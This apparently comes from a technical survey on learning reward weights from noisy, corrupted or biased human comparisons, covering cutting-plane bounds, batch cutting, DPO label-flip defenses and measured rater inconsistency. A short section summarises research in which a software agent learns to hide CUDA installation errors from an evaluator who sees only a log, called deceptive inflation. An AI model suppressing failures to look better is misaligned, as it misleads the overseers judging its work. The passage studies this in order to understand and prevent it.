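1. It chooses a surcharge y so that the vectors valuing the package at more than y + ε/2 have the same total mass as those valuing it below y − ε/2.
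2. It asks whether the package is worth more than y.
3. It multiplies the density by 3/2 on the side the answer supports and by 1/2 on the other side, and leaves the strip in between unchanged.

The two outer parts have equal mass, so the total stays at 1. Apart from the strip, this is the reweighting update for random errors with an assumed error rate of 1/4, but the guarantee here holds for false answers in any pattern.

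The proof tracks the mass of the neighborhood within ε/2 of w*. A false answer can at worst halve this mass. If the guess is off by at least ε and the answer is true, the whole neighborhood lies on the side the answer supports, beyond the strip, and its mass grows by 50%. After any other true answer, the neighborhood lies on the supported side or within the strip, so its mass can't fall. The learner needs the strip because without it, a hyperplane could pass through the neighborhood, and a true answer could reduce its mass.

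The neighborhood always contains a ball of radius ε/4 inside the starting ball, so its mass is at least (ε/4)^d at the beginning. It can never exceed 1. If L true answers follow large errors, then

(ε/4)^d × (1/2)^C × (3/2)^L ≤ 1,

and taking logarithms gives

L ≤ 1.71C + 2.47d ln(4/ε).

The C false rounds themselves can add at most C to the loss, so the total is O(C + d log(1/ε)). For ten weights and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 148 mistakes plus 2.71 for each false answer, even if the liar knows the algorithm. No method can achieve a bound of lower order, because an adversary can make the first C answers useless, and even a search without lies must make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

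Each false answer adds a constant number of mistakes to the bound, so the bound is high when false answers are common. If 10% of answers are false, it allows mistakes in about 27% of rounds in the long run. If more than 37% are false, it allows a mistake in every round.

The bound also counts only rounds with a large error, and the learner isn't told which rounds those are. In one dimension the bound becomes C + log n, without the C log log n term in the bound for the Rényi-Ulam game. Paes Leme and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because Rivest and colleagues counted every question and let n grow while C stayed fixed. A learner with no limit on C can't know when to stop, since any weight vector fits any record of answers if enough of them were false.

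Computation is a more immediate problem, because the density can take a different value in every cell formed by the hyperplanes, and T hyperplanes in d dimensions form up to order T^d cells.

For the absolute loss, Paes Leme and colleagues give a second method that runs in polynomial time. It queries the density's center of gravity c and then multiplies the density at each point w by a factor that changes linearly with w − c. The density remains log-concave (its logarithm is concave), so known sampling methods can find its center efficiently. The total loss is of order C₁ + d log T, where C₁ is the sum of the sizes of the errors in the person's values. If a traveler misjudges every trip by 1/T, all T answers count as corrupted, but C₁ is only 1, so false answers to near-ties add little to the loss.

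The second method can also learn from corrections, because it chooses c before it sees the direction of the cut. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* describes this kind of search as a "context-free" variant of contextual search. In both problems, the loss is the distance from w* to the hyperplane. If the method learned from corrections, a false push would lower the density around the right weights, but later pushes could raise it again.

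### Voting within a batch

Hypothesis space batch cutting, the method of Xie and colleagues, keeps a region of candidate rewards but makes each cut less strict. The learner collects a batch of N answers before each cut, then keeps every candidate that agrees with at least N − k of them, where k is the largest number of false answers expected in a batch. With k = 0, one contradiction removes a candidate, as in the ordinary rule. The true reward always survives if no batch contains more than k false answers.

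For three answers and k = 1, the learner keeps every candidate that agrees with at least two. The surviving set is a union of overlapping pieces and usually isn't convex, so Grünbaum's bound on central cuts no longer applies. Xie and colleagues don't need convexity, because they represent rewards as neural networks. They search for 16 networks that agree with enough of the answers, then plan the robot's motion using the average of the networks' rewards.

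The price of this caution is that wrong rewards survive longer. Suppose a wrong reward disagrees with the true one on m pairs in a batch. If k false answers all fall on those pairs, they support the wrong reward, which then contradicts only m − k answers. The learner removes it only if m − k > k, so

m > 2k.

With batches of 10 pairs and k = 2, a wrong reward is certain to be removed only if it disagrees with the truth on at least five pairs. With k = 5, it would have to disagree on at least 11 pairs, which is more than the batch contains, so no wrong reward is certain to be removed.

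A better voting rule can't lower this threshold within one batch. If two rewards disagree on 2k pairs and each matches k of the answers on those pairs, either could be the true one, with k false answers. Suppose a wrong reward has an even chance of disagreeing with the truth on each of ten pairs. If all ten answers are true, a strict cut removes it with a probability of 99.9%. If up to two answers may be false (k = 2), the chance that it disagrees on enough pairs for certain removal is 62%.

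Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of queries, but only for true answers. They ask about a pair only if the surviving candidates disagree on it. With probability at least 1 − η, the learned reward then mispredicts at most a share ε of the person's answers after order

ζ(v log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/η)) log(1/ε)

queries. Here v is the VC dimension of the reward model, the largest number of pairs that it can rank in every possible combination. The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how quickly uncertainty narrows. If a group of rewards each mispredict at most a share r of the answers, there is disagreement within the group on at most a share ζr of the pairs.

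This bound is of little practical use for Xie and colleagues' experiments. Each network has more than 130,000 parameters, which suggests an enormous v, and the bound concerns predicted answers instead of the reward's parameters. There is no bound for the cautious rule, and they only expect a higher k to require more queries.

The experimenters tested the method on six simulated control tasks. A program replaced the human, ranking short segments of motion by the true reward, and the experimenters flipped a random selection of its labels in each batch. For three of the tasks, they raised the share of false labels to 30%. The baseline fitted a Bradley-Terry model in the style of PEBBLE, an established preference-learning method. The table gives average scores over five runs under the true reward. Its second column gives the planner's scores when it uses the true reward.

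| Task | Known reward | Baseline, no false labels | Batch cutting, no false labels | Baseline, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walker-Walk | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Humanoid-Standup | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

Without false labels, the two methods performed similarly on the first two tasks. With 30% false labels, the baseline lost most of its score on Cartpole, while batch cutting lost about a fifth. In the other three tasks, a robot hand turned a cube or a toy bunny, and a four-legged robot stood on its hind legs. Batch cutting also scored higher than the baseline on these tasks, both without false labels and with 20% false labels.

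To tolerate 20% false labels, the learner used 800 answers on Cartpole instead of 500, and a third to a half more on the other tasks.

The tests also favored the method in two ways. Labels were flipped at random, although the lemma allows any pattern, and the learner knew the true share of false labels. In a separate test on the walker with 20% false labels, the learner scored about the same when it assumed 30%, but considerably lower when it assumed none.

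Real errors wouldn't fall evenly across the batches. If each answer were false with probability 0.2, independently of the others, 32% of batches of ten would contain more than two false answers. With k = 2, the true reward would have less than a 0.1% chance of surviving 20 batches. Other rewards that produce good behavior might remain, but the guarantee would no longer hold. Larger batches help because the share of false answers varies less from one batch to the next.

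### Flipped labels and random answers

All the methods so far assume that an answer is either exactly right or corrupted. Several papers from 2026 combine corruption with random answers from the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that a standard learner can perform worse than necessary if it treats all feedback as if it came from an ideal source.

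Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one comparison in each of T episodes, up to C of them flipped. It judges a policy by the average of its worst outcomes, those in the lowest share α. Its total loss is at most of order

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

up to logarithms and smaller terms, where κ depends on how choice probabilities respond to differences in reward. The first term remains even if nobody flips a label. The second grows in proportion to C, as in contextual search, but each flip now costs order d/(κα) instead of a constant. A learner that cares only about the worst 5% of outcomes has a limit per flip 20 times as high as one that averages over all of them. To limit the damage, Ni and Lai weight the answers by how uncertain the reward estimate is. In simulations of four kinds of attack, this consistently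 reduced the loss compared with an unweighted version.

With a fixed dataset, the learner can't repeat a question, and the error bounds depend on the corrupted fraction ρ. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), the best possible bounds under linear models are proportional to ρ, while those for data with narrower coverage have so far scaled with √ρ. At ρ = 0.01, these are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't remove this part of the error.

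Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend direct preference optimization against flipped labels. Many developers of language models use this method, which trains the model on the comparisons themselves without fitting a separate reward first. If the log-probability of a response is linear in its features, apart from a normalizing constant, then flipping one label changes that pair's gradient by β(x − y), where β is a training constant and x − y is the difference between the two responses' features. The change is the same at every stage of training, so the learner can calculate in advance how much damage each flip could do. Their first method removes the k pairs with the largest potential damage, where k is the assumed limit on flips, and their second gives such pairs less weight.

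The paper proves that training on the remaining pairs stays within a fixed distance of training on clean data, provided the parameters stay in a bounded region. But removing pairs introduces error even if nobody has flipped a label. Let S be the total potential damage of the k removed pairs, and N the number of pairs in the dataset. Without any defense, k flips shift the average gradient by at most S/N. The explicit bound for the trimmed dataset includes S/N, as a limit on the error from removing the pairs, plus the effect of flips among the remaining pairs. This worst-case bound is therefore no better than the bound without a defense.

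Trimming can still help when the remaining pairs give nearly the same gradient as the full dataset. In experiments on three public preference datasets, it helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the pairs that could do the most damage. Those are the pairs whose responses differ most in their features, and under the Bradley-Terry model they are often the most informative pairs a learner can ask about.

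## Consistent bias and rewards outside the assumed form

The bounds for false answers are useful only when false answers are fairly rare. A person with a consistent bias can answer half the questions falsely without contradicting themselves.

Suppose the traveler who values a minute at 40 cents wrongly believes that their employer refunds half of every fare. They will then pay up to 80 cents in listed fares to save a minute. Their answers follow other weights, w′, with a = 0.444 instead of 0.286. After ten questions, bisection has narrowed a to a range less than 0.001 wide around 0.444. All ten answers fit w′ exactly, even though five of them were false.

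Every guarantee for exact answers still holds here, with w′ in place of w*. The method converges to w′ at the full logarithmic rate, and the diameter certificate reports a tiny error.

*ABC-Align* (2026) includes a simulated teacher of this kind. The true weights w* are 20 random numbers from a normal distribution, and the teacher ranks outcomes using the weights w* + μv, where v is a random direction of length 1 and μ sets the strength of the bias. If μ = 2, v is perpendicular to w*, and w* has its typical length of about 4.5, the teacher's weights point 24 degrees away from the true ones and rank about 13% of random pairs differently. A learner that relies on this teacher alone ends up 24 degrees off, however many questions it asks.

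Much smaller biases also survive in large datasets. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose state during rating shifts their judgments in one direction on certain prompts. In its example, the chance of preferring one response rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A Bradley-Terry model that fits this probability exactly gives the response an extra reward of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of 0.53 more precise but does not remove the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) leaves out sampling noise and shows that a single statistic of the labelers' choices determines whether the learned reward favors agreeing with the user.

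Asking several people helps only if their biases differ. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each annotator's bias into a part that all annotators share and a remainder that averages to zero across them. The shared part depends only on the prompt and the response, so a reward function can include it. No single policy can reproduce the remainders unless they are all zero. In a cutting-plane search, the remainders could produce contradictory cuts, but a shared bias would be undetectable from the cuts.

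### Preferences and mistakes can explain the same answers

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into behavior and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer who knows the behavior π knows only that p(R) = π. Every reward is consistent with this equation, because for each reward there is a planner that produces π from it.

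The simplest case with comparisons is a reversed sign. Someone with weights w* who always picks the better outcome gives the same answers as someone with weights −w* who always picks the worse one. No comparison can tell the two people apart, and a cutting-plane learner finds w* only because it assumes that people pick the better outcome.

The simpler explanation isn't necessarily the right one either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both barely changes that length. Some of the shortest programs encode absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did.

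A sensible explanation has to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones. This part of their argument is informal because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

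If an agent assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the behavior gives it at least half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation. The rule that people always pick the better outcome is one such assumption, and a fixed tolerance δ is another.

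*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a narrower version of the problem, in which a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. For example, the traveler who expects a refund answers like an unbiased traveler who values a minute at 80 cents. The paper proposes intervening instead of only observing, with techniques borrowed from attacks that tamper with rewards. The learner could tell the traveler that the employer refunds nothing and ask again. If the new answers imply a value of 40 cents a minute, the earlier ones probably came from a false belief. The learner still has to assume that the informed answers are the right ones to learn from, which seems reasonable here.

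### When the person sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who can't see everything an AI system does. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. If the same events always produce the same observations, the standard method learns how good each outcome looks to the evaluator rather than how good it is, even with unlimited comparisons.

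In one example, a software agent has to install a graphics driver and the CUDA toolkit, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator suspects that the agent either skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the learned reward favors hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't optimal must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better partly because it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than an optimal policy would. In overjustification, the policy gives up some true reward to correct the evaluator's underestimates, for example by proving it did the work with a log full of details the evaluator doesn't want.

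A learner that knows what the evaluator believes can do better. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a belief as a vector of features. They give the example of a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball while evaluators thought it was grasping the ball. The praise was correct for the behavior the evaluators believed they saw. If x̂ and ŷ are the believed features of two outcomes, a preference for the first gives the valid cut

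w*·(x̂ − ŷ) ≥ 0.

For the traveler with the imaginary refund, the learner would halve the fares in its constraints and recover the correct 40 cents a minute. Suppose instead that the traveler never notices changes of trains. The traveler always believes the number of changes is zero, so no answer depends on the weight for changes. A learner that doesn't account for this oversight could infer that changes don't matter to the traveler. A learner that does account for it would leave the weight undetermined, because the answers provide no information about it.

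Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the value of any possible outcome. This holds if the believed features span all the feature combinations that can occur. Since nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré also let a broader model replace the true one, provided the broader model is complete and can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building such models from foundation models but leave experiments to later work.

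The evidence so far comes from small simulations. Lang and colleagues found that accounting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best policy in three of four cases where the standard method chose a bad one. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, the feedback left the reward ambiguous.

### A missing feature

The person may also judge perfectly while the learner uses the wrong features. Suppose the traveler values a minute at 40 cents but has a meeting in an hour, and arriving late would cost them another $10. The learner's only features are minutes and dollars.

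- Offered 20 minutes for $16 or 30 minutes for $10, the traveler picks the slower trip. According to the linear model, a minute is worth at most 60 cents.
- Offered 55 minutes for $19 or 65 minutes for $10, they pick the faster trip. A minute now seems to be worth at least 90 cents.

No weights satisfy both constraints, so the candidate region is empty, which at least shows that something is wrong. Recorded comparisons and corrections can empty the region, but central cuts can't, so a learner that makes only central cuts never gets this warning. If it asks about the short trips first, it discards everything above 60 cents and never tests 90 cents. If it asks about the meeting first, it discards everything below 90 cents, and if all its later questions are about short trips, it converges to 90 cents. In both cases it ends with a tiny region and no sign of the problem. To detect the problem,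 it would have to ask some questions that all the remaining candidates answer the same way.

A tolerance on each constraint can hide the contradiction. The smallest tolerance that leaves any candidate leaves exactly one, which values time at 75 cents a minute. That is wrong for both kinds of trip, because the traveler would pay only 40 cents a minute on a short trip but $14 for the ten minutes that get them to the meeting on time. More questions can change this compromise, but only adding a third feature, for arriving late, can make the reward linear again.

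### The price of finding the best wrong reward

When no available reward fits all the answers, the learner can still look for the one that predicts them best. Learning theorists call this the agnostic setting. Let ν be the error rate of that best reward on comparisons from a given source, and suppose the learner accepts an error rate of ν + ε. Here ε is the extra rate of prediction errors, not the distance from w*.

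Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that the learner may need ν²/ε² answers, even if it chooses its questions. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised this to order

dν²/ε²

for 2ε ≤ ν ≤ 1/4. Here d is the VC dimension, written v in the bound for batch cutting. For linear rewards, it equals the number of features.

The proof uses d comparisons that the available rewards can answer in every possible combination. One has an obvious answer and comes up most of the time. The others have total probability β = 2(ν + 2ε), and the person answers them almost at random, favoring one option with probability 1/2 + γ, where γ = ε/(ν + 2ε). Even the best reward is then wrong with probability β(1/2 − γ) = ν. To get within ε of this error rate, the learner has to identify the favored option in about three quarters of these comparisons, and each one takes on the order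 of 1/γ² answers. Since γ is about ε/ν when ε is small, the total is of order dν²/ε².

The person in this proof answers randomly, but the bound can also hold when the answers are consistent and the reward has the wrong form. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) notes that Kääriäinen's bound holds, up to logarithmic factors, even for a target that always gives the same answer to the same question. For example, without a feature for lateness, comparisons that look alike to the learner can get different answers, so the person seems to answer randomly.

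With ten features and ν = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 1,000 answers for ε = 0.01 and 100,000 for ε = 0.001. A count proportional to log(1/ε) would grow by only half over the same range. Random comparisons would take on the order of dν/ε² answers, so choosing the questions can still reduce the number of answers by a factor of about ten.

*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) gives an upper bound of order

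dν²/ε² × log(1/ε) + d log²(1/ε),

times a factor that depends on how the candidates disagree. As long as ε is larger than ν, the second term dominates and the count is close to logarithmic. With ν = 0.1, the two terms are equal at ε ≈ 0.06, and below that the first one takes over.

A learner can still use a nearly logarithmic number of answers if it accepts an error of a constant multiple of ν. For linear classifiers and normally distributed inputs, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a method that writes its own questions and reaches this error plus ε. It needs on the order of d answers times a power of log(1/ε), plus an extra term for classifiers that nearly always give the same answer. That term doesn't matter for comparisons, because swapping the options reverses the answer. Most of the answers are therefore needed to reduce the error from a constant multiple of ν to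 ν itself.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that some early methods might not converge to the best predictor even with unlimited answers, like the learner that settled on 90 cents. Their own method decides at random whether to ask each question, with a higher probability when the surviving candidates disagree more. It weights each answer by one over that probability to correct for the uneven choice of questions, and keeps every candidate whose weighted error is close to the lowest. In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, it needed less than a third of the labels to perform about as well as ordinary training.

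### Neural-network rewards

A neural network could learn the penalty for being late without a separate feature for it, which would lower ν. But the candidate region for a network is usually not convex.

Suppose the reward for an outcome with a single feature x is θ₁θ₂x, where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. If the person strictly prefers the outcome with the larger x, then θ₁θ₂ > 0, so the parameters are either both positive or both negative. The parameter values consistent with this answer form two opposite quadrants of the square. Their center of gravity is the origin, which lies in neither quadrant and gives every outcome the same reward.

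Other averages can be worse. The points (1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −1) both give the reward 0.1x. Their midpoint, (0.45, −0.45), gives about −0.2x, which reverses the ranking of every pair.

Grünbaum's guarantee no longer applies, and a nonconvex target has no separation oracle. Volume and distance in parameter space also no longer measure uncertainty about the reward. For example, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are opposite corners of the square but give the same reward. In a larger network, exchanging two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the reward.

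If two reward functions both rank x above y, so does their average. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* averages the networks' rewards, not their parameters, so it avoids the reversal in this example.

### Counting disagreements instead of volume

For rewards like these, learning theory replaces volume with quantities that depend on a reward's answers rather than its parameters, such as the VC dimension. If this dimension is finite, enough random comparisons will identify a reward close to the best available one. But according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number needed grows as a power of 1/ε, so a finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee that a logarithmic number of comparisons will be enough.

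The disagreement coefficient ζ, which also appears in the bound for batch cutting, shows whether choosing questions can help. It is defined using all the rewards that differ from the best one on at most a share s of comparisons. A comparison is in dispute if any of these rewards differs from the best one on it, and ζ is the smallest number for which the share of comparisons in dispute is at most ζs for every s.

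With two features and differences in uniformly random directions, ζ is 2, because weight vectors with an error of s can lie on either side of w*, and each side puts a share s of the comparisons in dispute. The learner asks only about the disputed comparisons, since it can predict the rest. A fixed number of answers is then enough to halve s with high probability, so the total number of answers grows roughly like log(1/ε). For linear classifiers with d features and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a version of the coefficient for smooth losses is at most of order √d. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) proves that the number of answers grows logarithmically whenever some candidate fits all the answers and the coefficient is bounded.

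The coefficient can be large even when the VC dimension is small. Suppose there are N equally common comparisons, and for each one there is a reward that differs from the best reward on that comparison alone. The VC dimension is 1, because no reward differs from the best one on two comparisons. But each of these rewards has an error of only 1/N, and together they disagree with the best reward on every comparison, so ζ = N. To be sure which reward is best, the learner has to ask all N questions.

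The star number of a class of rewards is the largest N for which the class contains this pattern. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that for errors of ν + ε and above, the coefficient is at most the smaller of the star number and 1/(ν + ε). A large network that can learn a single exception without changing its other answers has a large star number. In the worst case, choosing which questions to ask may then barely reduce the number needed.

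Even when ζ is small, these theorems guarantee accurate predictions only on comparisons from one source. They don't cover the unusual outcomes that an optimizer may find.

### Preferences with almost no structure

A still weaker assumption is that utilities are monotone, meaning that more of any feature is never worse. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* proves that this assumption is too weak for one task. In that task, two people have monotone utilities that take only the values 0 and 1. Among the nonnegative outcomes of length 1, the learner must find one that exactly maximizes the sum of their utilities. For every even d, any method that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with d in the worst case.

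In the proof, every set of d/2 features defines an outcome with equal amounts of those features and none of the others. Each person has a private list of these outcomes and is satisfied by any outcome that has at least as much of every feature as one on their list. Among outcomes of length 1, only the listed ones qualify, because adding anything to them would make them longer. Such an outcome therefore satisfies both people only if it is on both lists. By a standard theorem about communication, finding out whether the lists overlap requires the two people to exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries. There are 184,756 possible entries with 20 features, but only 20 with the six goals of the transplant study.

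The bound counts bits, so it applies to ratings and written answers as well as to comparisons. But it doesn't apply to finding one person's favorite outcome. For the utilities in the proof, about d comparisons are enough to do that if the learner can show outcomes of any length. The learner starts with an outcome that includes every feature and removes features one at a time, putting a feature back if the person is no longer satisfied without it. Learning the person's whole utility would still take exponentially many answers, since their list could be any collection of the sets.

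Zilberstein and colleagues use this result to justify assuming linear utilities, but weaker assumptions can also make the problem manageable. The utilities that make the problem hard jump from 0 to 1, and the outcomes that satisfy a person generally don't form a convex set. Scheinberg and Xiong assume no formula for the reward, but their conditions on preferences, which include convexity, rule out such utilities. Under these conditions, their descent method needs a number of comparisons only roughly proportional to d.

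## Query counts and error rates measured with people

The theorems give the number of answers needed for each pattern of human error, but only experiments can show which patterns occur. The most direct experiment is the heart-transplant study in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, in which people answered questions chosen by a partly cutting-plane method.

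### Priorities for a heart-transplant system

Surveys about organ allocation usually ask which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked what the whole system should achieve. Each option described the results of a policy with six numbers:

- the average years of life gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
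- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels

The screen showed both options side by side, with the difference between them on each line. In one example, Option B meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could pick either option or answer "too close to call", and they could explain their choice in writing.

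Before recruiting anyone, Zilberstein and colleagues ran simulations with six weights, using 20 random weight vectors for each accuracy target and at most 250 questions. Random questions never reached the target within that limit. Sieving took more than 100 questions at the stricter targets, and the analytic-center method took up to about 50. A hybrid of the two needed fewer questions than either, and fewer than minimax regret, which tries to limit the largest loss the remaining uncertainty could cause. Attribute-wise binary search needed about as few questions as the hybrid, but it is sensitive to noise, which was a major reason they chose the hybrid.

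Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, answering an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74) to reach a target error of 0.05 in the direction of their weights. This average is close to the simulated counts and to the guarantee for attribute-wise binary search, which would need at most 35 exact answers for this target. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, so the counts describe the roughly half of participants who were willing to keep comparing tables of six numbers.

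### Testing the learned weights on new answers

Each participant then answered ten random questions that the algorithm had not used. In the table, an answer counts as a match if the learned weights score the chosen option no more than the margin below the other option.

| Margin allowed | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
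| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The algorithm reached its accuracy target only if each person's answers fit a single set of weights almost exactly. The new answers test that assumption. If the learned weights were within 0.05 of the true ones, they would misjudge the difference in value between two outcomes by at most 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. Even with the study's tolerance of 0.01 added, the weights would match every answer at a margin of 0.1. But the learned weights missed 6.4% of these clear choices, so the assumption must be wrong for some participants. The misses don't show whether those people made random mistakes or had preferences that aren't linear.

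The fastest participant finished after 17 questions, during the cutting-plane phase. As explained earlier, the cuts in this study were so loose that the search could end in this phase only if the participant called a pair "too close to call" or gave answers that no single set of weights fits exactly. Inconsistent answers can therefore make the search end sooner, so a low question count isn't a sign of reliable answers.

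Zilberstein and colleagues compared the learned weights with three language models (gpt-5.4-mini, gpt-6-luna and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model) for the 13 participants who had explained at least one choice in writing. The weights predicted 82.3% of the new answers correctly. The language models predicted 65% to 73% correctly when given each person's earlier answers and explanations, and 72% to 79% when also given the weights. A third method used a language model only when the weights predicted a difference of 0.1 or less. It got 75% to 78% right, so the language models did worse than the weights on those close pairs. The best language-model result was only four answers out of 130 behind the weights, and a stronger model might do better, but the written explanations didn't help these models find preferences that the linear reward had missed.

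On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list and only 0.04 to distance. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximize the averaged reward. In a simulation based on 2019 data, the policy achieved 95% of the score of an allocation made with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. These scores use the learned weights, so they can't show whether the weights are right.

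### Market research and robotics

Other user studies provide less evidence about question counts. The conjoint survey described earlier didn't compare polyhedral questions with any other kind. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* tests its extension of the method on synthetic answers. It also cites an ellipsoidal version by Sauré and Vielma, designed for surveys in which people make many errors.

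In robotics, Bıyık reports experiments ranging from driving simulations to lower-body exoskeletons. As in the directional-correction games described earlier, a real user's true weights are unknown, so the learned weights cannot be compared with them.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can measure inconsistency by repeating questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people answered the same six questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the three questions that divided participants, and 1% of the time or less on the three where almost everyone agreed. Few of these changes can have been misclicks, because a window asked participants to confirm each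 choice and they chose to go back on fewer than 2% of the repeated questions.

A question that divides a group may still be easy for each person in it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, therefore measured difficulty separately for each of 404 participants. They fitted weights to a person's answers to other questions and used them to estimate how close the two patients were in that person's view. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question, and did so more often when the patients were close by this estimate. This is good evidence that errors concentrate on near-ties, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

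People are less consistent about chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

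If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, two answers agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). An agreement rate of 68.0% corresponds to p = 0.2, the rate used in the earlier examples of random mistakes. The rates for "much better" and "slightly better" correspond to about 0.15 and 0.29. These are rough upper estimates, since some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The gap between the two groups fits the near-tie pattern, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. Still, about a quarter of the strong preferences changed within three days. A learner that models errors only on near-ties would be too confident in such answers, and would also need to allow for mistakes on easy questions.

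Repeating a question reveals only errors that vary between answers, but changing the format can expose some of the consistent ones. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which studied people and language models as judges, about 60% of the feedback could yield contradictory preferences depending on whether the judges rated responses separately or ranked them. Among the human answers, 31% of rankings and 41% of ratings were ties. Majority votes can't remove an error caused by the format, because it recurs every time the learner uses that format.

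Rewording also changes answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings each person gave to nearly identical material within each of two datasets. In PRISM, 19.9% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 35.7%, but this includes prompts that differ in harmfulness. For prompts that mean the same thing, 29% of the pairs differed by more than 15 points. These are ratings of single items, so they don't translate directly into an error rate for comparisons.

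### Asking different people

Developers of language models usually pool answers from many annotators. Published figures for their agreement vary widely. Many datasets report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of 40,476 human-annotated comparisons, and *TaP* (2025), which checked its annotations on 300 prompts, both report high agreement. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare the output of a system that generates research ideas with that of other systems. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual answers behind two older datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

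| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |
| *TaP* | Agreement between annotators | Close to 80% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Exactly the same answer | 44.0% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | No opposite preferences | 90.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |

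Some of the variation comes from quality checks done after people answer. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reported a kappa of 0.465 for the first ratings of helpfulness and 0.706 after checks that included at least two human reviews of each annotation. The lower figure is a better guide for a learner that has to use each answer as it arrives.

Ties explain another part of the disagreement. In the research-idea comparisons, two people gave exactly the same answer less than half the time, but they preferred opposite options only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person preferred an option and the other called it a tie, which a learner with a tolerance could handle.

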